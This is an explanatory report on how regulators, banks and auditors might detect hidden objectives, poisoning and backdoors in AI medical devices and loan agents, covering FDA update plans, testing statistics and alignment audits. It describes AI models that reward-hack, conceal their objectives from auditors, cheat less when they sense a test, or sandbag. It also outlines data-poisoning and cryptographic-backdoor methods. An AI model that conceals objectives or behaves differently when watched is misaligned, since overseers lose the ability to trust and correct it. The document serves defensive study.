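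When an update passes, the manufacturer documents it in its own quality records and releases it. If the manufacturer later files a new submission for the device, it should summarise the updates, but the FDA does not intend to re-examine whether they were adequate.

A competitor that cites a device with planned updates as a predicate must compare its product with the version from before those updates, so an update the FDA never examined does not immediately become a benchmark. But once the FDA clears a later submission that includes the update, the updated device can also serve as a predicate. An insurer preference could enter through routine retraining, remain in the device through that later review, and become part of the standard for other products.

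### How many devices have plans

PCCPs were still uncommon in 2024. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) read the public summaries of all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 of them (16.7%). Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The study breaks the plans down by specialty and country, but not by the type of change they allow.

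*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one such change, a retraining of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated software had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and the manufacturer had to show that it was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients. The protocol is reasonable for finding an update that makes the software less accurate, but it would find a hidden preference only if one of the subgroups happened to match the people affected.

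### A retrained device that passes every test

Suppose the authorised X-ray device has no planted rule. Its model reads each scan together with the header, because the patient's age and the scanner's settings help it interpret the image. A year later, the manufacturer retrains it on new scans, as the plan allows. Someone has poisoned the new data by taking several hundred scans that show collapsed lungs in one insurer's patients and relabelling them as normal, so the model now gives that insurer's patients lower scores. An honest mistake in one insurer's records could have the same effect.

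The manufacturer tests the updated model on 2,000 scans with intact headers, none of which the developers have seen. Independent radiologists find a collapsed lung in 400 of the scans, and 20 of those patients have the targeted insurer.

| Line of the protocol | Authorised version | Retrained version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 90% | 86% (344 of 400) | 91% (364 of 400) | Pass |
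| Specificity of at least 88% | 90% | 90% | Pass |
| Sensitivity no lower than before for either sex, any age group or any hospital | 84% to 88% | 89% to 93% | Pass |

Among the insurer's 20 patients, the device flagged 17 before the retraining and 14 afterwards. Among the other 380, the number rose from 327 to 350, so the total increased from 344 to 364. The update is better for most patients, so the manufacturer has no obvious reason to look further.

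The protocol's line on subgroups would have to change. The manufacturer could add insurers to the list of subgroups, but a fall from 17 to 14 might be chance. If the update fails only when a decline is statistically significant, it will probably still pass. The protocol could instead require the manufacturer to show that sensitivity has not fallen by more than five percentage points for any insurer. Twenty patients would usually be too few to show that, even for an update with no hidden objective, so the manufacturer would need many more scans for every insurer.

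A simpler requirement would be that changing any header field except age and scanner settings must not move a scan's urgency score by more than one point. The manufacturer would rerun each test scan with a different insurer's name and compare the scores. If the new name moved some scores by 15 points, the update would fail. This test can use all 2,000 scans instead of 20, and its author need not suspect insurers in particular. However, it would miss a model that recognised the insurer's patients from the image itself.

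The FDA's example questions for manufacturers give a reviewer some grounds to ask for such a line. They include which high-risk subgroups need testing, and what would prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to affect the model's performance. The best time to ask is before authorising the plan, because the line would then apply to every later update under it.

If the manufacturer had also taken the test scans' labels from the altered records used for training, the collapsed lungs that the device missed in the insurer's patients would count as normal scans correctly left in the queue. The FDA asks manufacturers to justify how they establish each patient's true condition, which could expose the faulty labels.

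A manufacturer of a device that writes reports might use a language model to grade the drafts and choose between updates. An update chosen this way could score higher with the grader without being better for patients, much as Anthropic's deliberately flawed model learned to get high scores from reward models. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on PCCPs sets no validation thresholds for such graders. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change a grader selected, but acknowledges that the proposal is untested and that much of the evidence on graders comes from preprints.

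### How a bank decides to revalidate

A bank has no equivalent of a PCCP, because no agency approves its models before use. The bank decides which changes are important enough to require repeating some or all of the validation. The 2011 guidance called for validation of material changes as well as an annual review. SR 26-2 dropped the annual review.

A bank's policy might require revalidation when the vendor adds an input or re-estimates the formula on recent loans, when the bank starts using the score for another product, or when errors pass a set limit. For smaller updates, the bank might look at how many scores change. Suppose it revalidates only if more than 5% of applicants' scores change by more than 10 points. If the vendor used an update to add the broker rule, 2% of applicants' scores would change by 20 points, so the bank would accept the update without revalidating the score.

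The same comparison could expose the rule if the validator listed the applicants whose scores moved most and looked for what they had in common. They would all have come from the same broker.

A bank is better placed than the FDA to test updates because its validator can test the new version before the bank uses it. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer may be the only one to test an update. But the FDA can hold a manufacturer to the plan it submitted, while a bank can usually waive its own policy when it wants an update quickly.

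### When the vendor changes a hosted model without notice

These policies depend on the bank knowing about the change. The loan agent's language model is hosted, meaning it runs on its supplier's computers and the agent sends it requests over the internet. The supplier could replace the model without anything changing on the bank's systems. The vendor could also rewrite the instructions that its software sends with each request, which would change the agent's behaviour but not the model's version number.

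The bank can ask for a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice before any change. But the vendor can promise only what its own supplier has promised, and suppliers eventually retire old versions. With notice, the bank would at least know when to test again.

To detect unannounced changes, the bank can submit the same test applications every week. Most banks would probably track the overall approval rate. Suppose an update makes the agent approve 90% of borderline applicants from the favoured broker, instead of 70%. If these applicants make up 2% of the test set, the overall rate rises from 70% to 70.4%, which is well within normal weekly variation.

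A better test would submit the same 100 borderline applications under two brokers' names. Before the update, the agent approves about 70 in each set. Afterwards, it approves about 90 for the favoured broker and 70 for the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in five years of weekly tests. But the test would have to include the favoured broker, and a bank with 50 brokers would need 5,000 runs a week to cover them all.

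Medical devices that rely on a hosted model could have the same problem. If the supplier changed the model without notice, the manufacturer might unknowingly sell a device whose modification protocol had not been followed. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devotes a separate question to updates of third-party foundation models, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a summary by the consultancy Innolitics. The agency also suggests retesting a modified device on the same capabilities as before, possibly under a PCCP. Repeating the same tests would catch a loss of skill but would again miss any preference they cannot measure.

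### Adverse-event reports and recalls

Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies partly on reports of harm. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. These reports work best for sudden, visible failures. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after sale, notes that the FDA's database cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because it is not a reportable event.

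A recall corrects or removes a product that breaks the law, often because of a fault. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single device could have several. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors.

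Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) happened within 12 months of the device's clearance, about double the rate that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. That percentage is a share of recall events, and an estimated 96.6% of devices got through their first year without a recall. The recalled devices averaged three events each, with wide variation, so a few devices may account for many of the early events.

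Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for factors such as specialty and type of manufacturer. A later study of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker support for that link. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, and the recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. But in a model that accounted for the timing of recalls and other device characteristics, the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference.

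The more useful result for hidden objectives is that a device with no reports against it can still have faults. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse-event database and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no matching report for 826 of the 903 devices, though some reports may exist under names the search missed. Still, 22 of the 43 recalls involved devices from that group.

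Recall counts can also miss faults that manufacturers fix through software updates. Lee and colleagues had to leave out updates that were not labelled as recalls. If the X-ray device's manufacturer discovered the insurer preference and removed it in the next retraining, the correction might not appear in such a study.

### Why thinly spread harm may produce no report

Suppose 100 hospitals use the retrained X-ray device, and each sees 100 patients a year with a collapsed lung, five of whom are covered by the targeted insurer. The device flags 70% of the insurer's patients and 92% of the others. It would miss about nine patients a year at each hospital, compared with about eight without the preference.

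Nobody at a single hospital would notice one extra missed patient a year. A radiologist who later saw the scan would know that the device misses some collapsed lungs, and might reasonably treat this as an ordinary miss. Many of these patients would recover after a longer wait. Even if somebody reported a case, the report would probably not mention the patient's insurer.

Across all 100 hospitals, the preference delays about 110 patients a year. The pattern is easy to see in the combined records, because the device flags only about 350 of the insurer's 500 patients instead of 460. But the hospitals do not routinely pool these records, and each has too few cases to see the pattern alone.

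### Monitoring performance in use

Performance monitoring could fill this gap because it does not depend on someone recognising an injury. In its guidance on PCCPs, the FDA asks how a manufacturer will notice performance changes in particular groups of patients, how it will track misdiagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. Malek, in *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*, describes a wider effort that began on 30 September 2025, when the agency asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use.

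The FDA's 2026 discussion paper includes several options for generative AI devices. According to Innolitics, manufacturers might periodically repeat the premarket tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, or watch for drift. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of the supervising.

Random sampling would be a slow way to find the insurer preference. If one X-ray in 200 shows a collapsed lung, a quarterly review of 500 scans would include two or three. Only 5% of those patients would have the targeted insurer, so clinicians would see a collapsed lung in one of that insurer's patients about once every two years. Drift monitoring has a better chance if it tracks results by insurer, because the rate for the targeted insurer's patients would drop on the day each hospital installed the update. The manufacturer could then restore the previous version while it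 investigated, but this wouldn't remove the preference if it had been in the device from the start.

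## Working out what an accuracy test can reveal

An accuracy test compares a system's outputs with the right answers on a sample of cases. Whether it reveals a hidden preference depends on how many of the sampled cases the preference affects, and on whether anyone knows the right answers for those cases. The loan and hospital figures below are illustrative.

### A preference that affects few cases

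Suppose a bank tests the loan agent on 10,000 past applications for which experienced underwriters have agreed the right decisions. An honest version of the agent would match the underwriters on 9,200 files, an accuracy of 92.0%. The favoured broker is small in this example and sent only 50 of the files. The agent's preference for the broker leads it to approve 10 of those clients whom it would otherwise have correctly refused, so its accuracy falls to 91.9%.

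Accuracy also varies by chance from one sample of files to another. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0027,

or about 0.27 percentage points. The preference lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points, which is well within that variation. The bank has no honest version of the agent for comparison either. It sees a score of 91.9%, and if its pass mark is 90%, the agent passes.

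A larger test could solve this, but the bank would need about 294,000 files before a drop of 0.1 points equalled two standard errors. It would also have to know that the score should have been 92.0%, and the overall score would not show that the extra errors came from one broker.

The same errors are obvious in the broker's own files.

| Files tested | Errors expected without the preference | Errors with it | Typical chance variation |
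|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 800 | 810 | About 27 either way |
| The broker's 50 | 4 | 14 | About 2 either way |

If the agent's true error rate for these clients were 8%, it would make 14 or more errors in 50 files only about once in 40,000 tests. All 10 extra errors are wrong approvals, so counting wrong approvals separately from wrong refusals would make the pattern even clearer.

To make this comparison, the tester has to suspect that the model favours some broker, but does not have to know which one. If 200 brokers had each sent 50 files, the bank could compare them all. The chance that at least one of the fairly treated brokers would reach 14 errors is about 0.5%, so the favoured broker would still stand out.

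A tester who doesn't know which field matters has a harder job. A computer could search combinations of branch, employer, loan length and many other details. But if it searched 100,000 groups of 50 files, two or three groups would have 14 or more errors by chance. The bank could then retest the suspicious groups on new files, where a real preference should reappear and most chance patterns would not. That would work if the search included the broker's clients as a group and the bank had enough new files from them.

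### Behaviour that a small study never triggers

A hidden behaviour with a rare trigger may not occur in the test. Suppose the X-ray device lowers a patient's urgency score only when the insurer's name appears together with an unusual scanner setting, which happens in one case in 1,000. In a study of 300 patients, the chance that none triggers the behaviour is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%.

More generally, if a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of not seeing it in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing, set this chance to 5%:

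(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a tester sees no failures in 300 cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 cases has a rate of 0.1%, about a tenth of that limit.

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that 300 cases miss it | Cases needed for a 95% chance of including it |
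|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |

Drug safety specialists use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. Subgroups are smaller, so the upper limits are much higher. If 15 of the 300 patients have the targeted insurer and the device makes no mistakes on them, the rule gives an upper limit of 20% on its error rate for them. The approximation is rough for so few patients, but the exact figure is still 18%.

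The rule also assumes that the tester would recognise the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for a side effect before relying on a report that none occurred. When the X-ray device misses a collapsed lung because of the trigger, the error looks like any other missed collapsed lung. Among 3,000 patients with collapsed lungs, a device with 90% sensitivity would miss about 300 for ordinary reasons, and the trigger would add about three more. A tester who ran the 2,995 cases in the table would therefore probably encounter the behaviour without noticing it.

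Drug researchers deal with this by adding a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller. If none of them had developed liver problems, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases even if the drug was harmless, so they also followed similar patients who had not taken it. Running the same scans with and without the trigger would be more precise, but a device reviewer would first have to guess what the trigger was.

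Someone who plants a trigger can make it much rarer than one in 1,000. If the trigger is an eight-letter password, there are about 209 billion possibilities, so a tester trying them at random would need more than 600 billion attempts for a 95% chance of finding it.

More cases help only if the test resembles real use. A trigger that depends on the insurer's name will never activate on scans that omit it, even three million of them. A larger sample also won't help if the model behaves differently because it detects the test, or deliberately underperforms on it (sandbagging).

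### Outcomes that nobody records

The underwriters in the first example supplied a right answer for every file. Outcomes analysis has no such answers for refused applicants, because the bank never lends to them.

Suppose the agent discriminates against a rival broker's clients instead of favouring its own broker's. The rival sends 100 applicants. An honest agent would approve 80 of them, but this one approves only the 40 safest.

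| | Honest agent | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clients approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved clients who default | 4 (5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Refused clients who would have repaid | 14 | 51 |

The bank can fill in only the first two rows. The hostile agent has a lower default rate than the honest one, so it looks better. The harm is in the third row, which repayment records cannot show. Favouritism is easier to detect this way because bad loans eventually default, while good applicants whom the bank refuses go elsewhere and leave it no repayment record.

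The bank can still see that it approves 40% of the rival's clients and perhaps 80% of everyone else's. The vendor might reply that the rival sends weaker applicants. The bank could then check whether other brokers' clients with similar finances repaid the loans it approved. If they did, the rival's clients probably would have too, unless they differ in some way the application does not show. A more direct check, though it would mean accepting some losses, would be to approve a few refused applicants at random and see who repays. In this example, 15% of the rival's refused clients would default. If 30% of the applicants an honest agent refuses would normally default, the bank would see the difference after enough of these loans.

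Medical software creates the same gap when it decides who gets further tests. The triage device doesn't decide this, because a radiologist eventually reads every scan it sorts. Suppose instead that a program selects patients for a follow-up scan, and that it selects 40 of the 50 who have a disease. If nobody else gets the scan, the hospital finds only those 40 cases, so the program's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 80%. If a hidden preference made the program pass over five more of these patients, the hospital would find 35 cases, and the apparent sensitivity would still be 100%. Some of the missed patients will seek care when they develop symptoms, but perhaps years later or at another hospital.

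*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with a hypothetical tax authority. The authority buys a model that is 90% accurate at predicting fraud. Its staff audit the tax returns that the model flags and approve the rest without examining them. The supplier has secretly made the model pass everyone on a list of favoured people. No audit will show that the model is wrong about those people, because nobody audits them. The supplier could also have its enemies flagged, but that would be riskier, since staff might wonder why so many of those audits found nothing wrong.

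Random audits of returns that the model passed would help. The n in the rule of three would then be the number of returns audited, not the number the model processed. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare there, but the same report from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

### Poisoned medical models that kept their test scores

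In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested whether standard medical benchmarks would expose language models trained on false information. The researchers simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

The dataset was The Pile, a large collection of text that developers often use to train language models. The technology news site TechSpot reports that the researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile mentioned these topics more than 14 million times. The researchers used an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, to write convincing misinformation, then made altered copies of The Pile in which this misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material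 in one of the three fields. Models trained on these copies produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

The researchers then reduced the amount of misinformation to see how little would still have an effect. When it made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report a 4.8% increase in harmful responses to adversarial prompts at the same level. These figures are not directly comparable because the first is a total and the second is an increase.

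The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers used. This may be partly because a benchmark averages results over many subjects, which dilutes the effect of errors on the targeted topics. Dilution is probably not the only cause, since the models also produced more harmful content outside those topics. A score on a fixed set of questions may be a poor guide to what a model writes in response to other prompts. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from the study that benchmark performance alone cannot be a primary safety signal.

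The researchers also estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a much larger model from Meta, would take 40,000 false articles, costing less than $100 to generate. Artsi and colleagues report that about 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources, so an attacker would not need access to the developer's computers. Changing the models' instructions and training them further on how to respond did not undo the damage.

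The researchers' proposed defence checks the model's answers instead of the model. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Software picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks whether the graph supports what the answer says about them. Artsi and colleagues report that the software caught 91.9% of harmful answers (its recall) and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, says the screening runs in nearly real time and works with any model.

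This defence does not require knowing who poisoned the data or which topics they chose. But it works because the poisoned models made false medical statements, and a model with a hidden objective might not make any. A report that describes one insurer's patient as less urgent might be medically defensible. The loan agent could likewise help its broker by leaving out a question, which a database of facts cannot reveal.

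### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

A skilled supplier could make a hidden mechanism much harder to find than the poisoned data in that study. The undetectable mechanism in the 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues is a backdoor with a secret key. Anyone with the key can get the output they want by making a small change to any input. In the paper's bank example, the supplier illegally sells loan applicants advice on which minor details to change to get approved.

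The strength of the result depends on the tester's access. With black-box access, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This holds for any model, as long as secure digital signatures exist, which much of online commerce already depends on. The two models would therefore have practically the same accuracy on any test set. Even someone who obtained a few triggered inputs could not use them to create new ones.

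Goldwasser and colleagues proved, though only for particular training methods, that even a tester with white-box access and the training data cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since extended white-box undetectability to a large class of deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish backdoored networks in this class from those without backdoors.

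The 2022 paper shows that the black-box kind of backdoor can survive further rounds of the usual training procedure, so a bank that retrained the model on its own loan data might not remove it.

The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors are possible, but it isn't evidence that any vendor has used one. It also covers only what a tester can learn from the model, and a bank can learn from its loans too. If the broker used a secret key to get weak applications approved, the bank could still notice the extra defaults by sorting its loans by broker, even if it never found the backdoor.

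### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A bank might be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each input so that the attacker's small changes no longer work. The bank must know roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can design the backdoor to withstand it, and too much noise makes the model useless for ordinary applicants.

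In the 2024 paper with the tax example, Goldwasser and colleagues develop a more general approach. The bank asks the model about randomly chosen cases that are mathematically related to the applicant's, and works out the applicant's result from those answers instead of relying on the model's direct answer. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

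For example, suppose that the chance of repayment rises and falls in a straight line with income and debt. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and debts of $10,000 should then score halfway between these two invented people:

| | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| First invented person | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Second invented person | $60,000 | $16,000 |

The bank can score many such pairs and combine the results. A backdoor that responds to some detail of the real application will probably not respond to the invented ones, and the supplier cannot predict which pairs the bank will choose.

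This approach needs only black-box access and can work however maliciously the supplier designed the model, provided the model is accurate on average. The main condition is that the true relationship between inputs and right answers must be close to a simple mathematical form, such as a straight line, a polynomial or a small decision tree. Repayment might meet that condition for some loans. But nobody has a simple formula that turns the pixels of an X-ray into a diagnosis, or a loan file into a fair written recommendation. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

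A bank with enough repayment records could also avoid the vendor's backdoor by training and using its own model. The mathematical method is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

A third possibility is to catch the trigger when someone uses it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a monitor that examines one input at a time and decides whether it activates a backdoor. They assume that the attacker must be able to make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, and they prove that an efficient monitor then exists for any type of model that a computer can efficiently learn from examples.

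Christiano and colleagues also found an especially fast monitor for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs many questions to single them out, so the monitor flags any input that takes unusually many questions. The proof that this works assumes that every possible input is equally likely, which is not true of loan applications. For computer programs in general, they prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient monitor can always succeed.

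Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors because they are concerned about aims that arise in training. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, published by the Alignment Research Center, where they did this work, describes an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. Such a system would resemble a backdoored model whose trigger is any sign that training is over. They note that the analogy is flawed because nothing makes the trigger random when the behaviour arises in training. They also doubt defences that rely on training another model, because similar training produced the problem. They see more promise in methods that examine how a model computes its answer, but have few examples. On the other hand, a developer investigating an accidental aim would have the full training data and history, which might be enough to find the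 trigger.

Defenders also have better prospects against a backdoor planted only by mislabelling training data, as when altered scans taught the retrained X-ray device to disadvantage one insurer's patients. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with white-box access can reconstruct the trigger rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If the attacker's examples were enough to teach the model the rule, similar examples can teach it to the defender's model. This does not contradict the 2022 theorem, because the backdoors in that theorem are not planted through the labels.

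Kaneko tested the idea on four language models. When the attacker used a simple secret rule and 10,000 triggered examples, the models learned to tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy. The defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was too hard to learn, both sides did no better than chance, so the attacker had no working backdoor.

The defender still needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. Kaneko tried generating them with software that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight phrases, but usually failed with ten. Otherwise, examples have to come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from investigations after something goes wrong. For the X-ray device, that would mean collecting scans that received the wrong urgency score because of the patient's insurer,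 and a reviewer who had not thought of insurers would not know which scans to collect.

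## Running an alignment audit

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether an AI model has undesired objectives or behaviours. It can help when nobody knows the trigger or the right answers, because the auditor tries to identify the model's objectives instead of counting its errors. The auditor decides which objectives would be unacceptable, obtains access to the model, forms and tests hypotheses, looks for the cause of anything suspicious, and reports how much confidence the work justifies. Researchers developed most of the techniques for language models, so more of the techniques apply to the loan agent than to the X-ray classifier.

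### Deciding which objectives would be unacceptable

Language models have many harmless quirks, so an auditor who looks for any odd behaviour will find plenty. A written list of unacceptable objectives helps the auditor decide which oddities to pursue. For the loan agent, the bank might list helping a particular broker, helping the vendor, and putting speed ahead of checking files. It can't name every possible beneficiary, so it might add a general entry for any objective that makes the agent's work depend on who profits from the loan.

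Each entry should include a prediction. If the agent aims to close files quickly, it should ask everyone fewer questions when the queue is long. If it aims to help one broker, it should ask that broker's clients fewer questions however long the queue is. The two objectives could look alike in last month's records, particularly if the broker's loans tend to close quickly. An auditor can tell them apart by varying the broker and the queue length separately.

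### Obtaining access

Many techniques need only black-box access. Some need slightly more, such as permission to write the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or the start of the model's reply. Others require the weights, earlier versions of the model or the training data. The loan agent's vendor controls its own system prompt and fine-tuning data, but the language model's supplier controls the rest, so the bank may need agreements with both.

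An outsider can partly make up for limited access by questioning the developer. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested the model through its programming interface and used information from a questionnaire and a researcher interview. METR was assessing how far the model could automate AI research, not auditing its objectives, but an auditor could use the same arrangement. METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. A bank that relies on an audit report should ask whether the developer could review and edit it.

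### Conversations that vary the stakes and the observer

An auditor can test a hypothesis by putting the model in situations where the suspected objective would change its behaviour. For the loan agent, the auditor might submit a borderline file from the favoured broker with a note that the broker needs one more approval this month to earn a bonus. An agent doing its approved job should ignore the note. If the agent becomes more lenient when the favoured broker has more to gain, it is adjusting its behaviour to an outcome, which is better evidence of an objective than favouring the broker's files by the same amount every time. The auditor should try the same note with other brokers, since some agents might give in to anyone who pleads.

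The auditor can also vary whether the model appears to be under observation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.2 had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative, because it comes from a couple of days' work and a single task.

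An auditor could combine both ideas for the loan agent. Suppose it approved borderline files at these rates:

| | Favoured broker | Other brokers |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 90% | 70% |
| A note says the bank is validating the agent | 71% | 70% |

The top row shows the preference, and the bottom row shows that the agent suppresses it when it expects scrutiny. But if the agent recognised the test without the note, both rows would look like the bottom one, so the test files need to be realistic. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure of how easily its automated audit conversations can be distinguished from real use, and studied whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments made the conversations more convincing. A bank could similarly build its test files from old applications.

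Writing and running hundreds of such conversations by hand is slow, so AI companies use one model to question another. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A separate judge model scores the tested model on roughly 30 aspects of its behaviour. The investigator can also rewind a conversation. With the loan agent, it could return to the point where the agent decided whether to ask about a gap in employment, change only the broker's name, and let the agent decide again.

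### Interviews and prefilled answers

An auditor can ask a model about its objectives. In Anthropic's exercise, auditors asked the model that sought high scores from reward models to rate itself on various traits, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Direct questions about its objective were less useful, because its developers had trained it not to reveal the reasons for its behaviour.

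Auditors have several ways around such training. One is prefilling, where the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. When auditors supplied an opening that looked like private notes about what not to mention, the model sometimes wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models. With the loan agent, an auditor might begin a file note with "I did not ask about the gap because" and see what the agent adds.

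The auditor can also make the model write the user's side of the conversation. Training in concealment usually covers only the model's own replies, so the model may conceal less when it writes as the user. The auditor can also give the model an unfinished description of an assistant that behaves strangely and let it complete the explanation.

These methods are unreliable. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt Anthropic's model using Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. They report that in the original work, having the model write as the user revealed relevant information in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a description did so in 11.4%. At 1.2%, an auditor would need about 250 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer. In the replication, both methods worked until the researchers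 trained the model to resist interrogation, and almost never worked afterward.

A confession may also be false. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five models that each had a different hidden behaviour, such as omitting obvious risks, when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review their answers. They also built five matching models without hidden behaviours. They tried ten prefilling and role-playing methods on all ten models, with 100 answers per method. The behaviour appeared about as often in the models without it as in the models hiding it. If the loan agent completed the file note by saying it trusted the broker, the auditor would have to try the same opening on a comparable agent with no known preference before drawing a conclusion.

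### The blind auditing game

Marks and colleagues ran the exercise at Anthropic in 2025 as a blind game, in which the auditors did not know what was wrong with the model. The researchers had used invented documents about a University of Oxford study to teach the model about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make. One was a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes, but another was an aversion to recommending that people see a doctor, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One way Marks and colleagues made the model conceal its objective was to teach it that reward models penalise any admission of it.

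Four teams with different levels of access to the model and its training data then investigated. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic showed them one of the strange behaviours and asked them to identify its underlying cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams correctly answered that the model was exploiting mistakes by reward models. All three had found the small part of the training data that described these mistakes. They could then read the full list of mistakes in the data or ask the model what it knew about them.

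On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a language model's activations (the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text) into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until one led to text about reward models' mistakes.

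Anthropic later found that an ordinary search engine that ranks documents by similarity of meaning could find the same training documents from the same sentence, so finding them didn't require access to the model's internal activity. The autoencoder was more useful when the auditor started from a strange behaviour. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe returned only recipes, while the autoencoder showed that features for reward models' mistakes were active as the model wrote one. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

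The fourth team, the only one that failed, could not see the training data. A bank that buys the loan agent is in much the same position, because it can query the agent but cannot search its training data. Even the vendor may hold only its own fine-tuning data. In the game, the revealing documents came from an earlier stage of training, which the company that supplies the language model would normally carry out. A device maker that builds on a purchased foundation model would also lack that earlier data, and could truthfully tell the FDA that its own data contained nothing suspicious.

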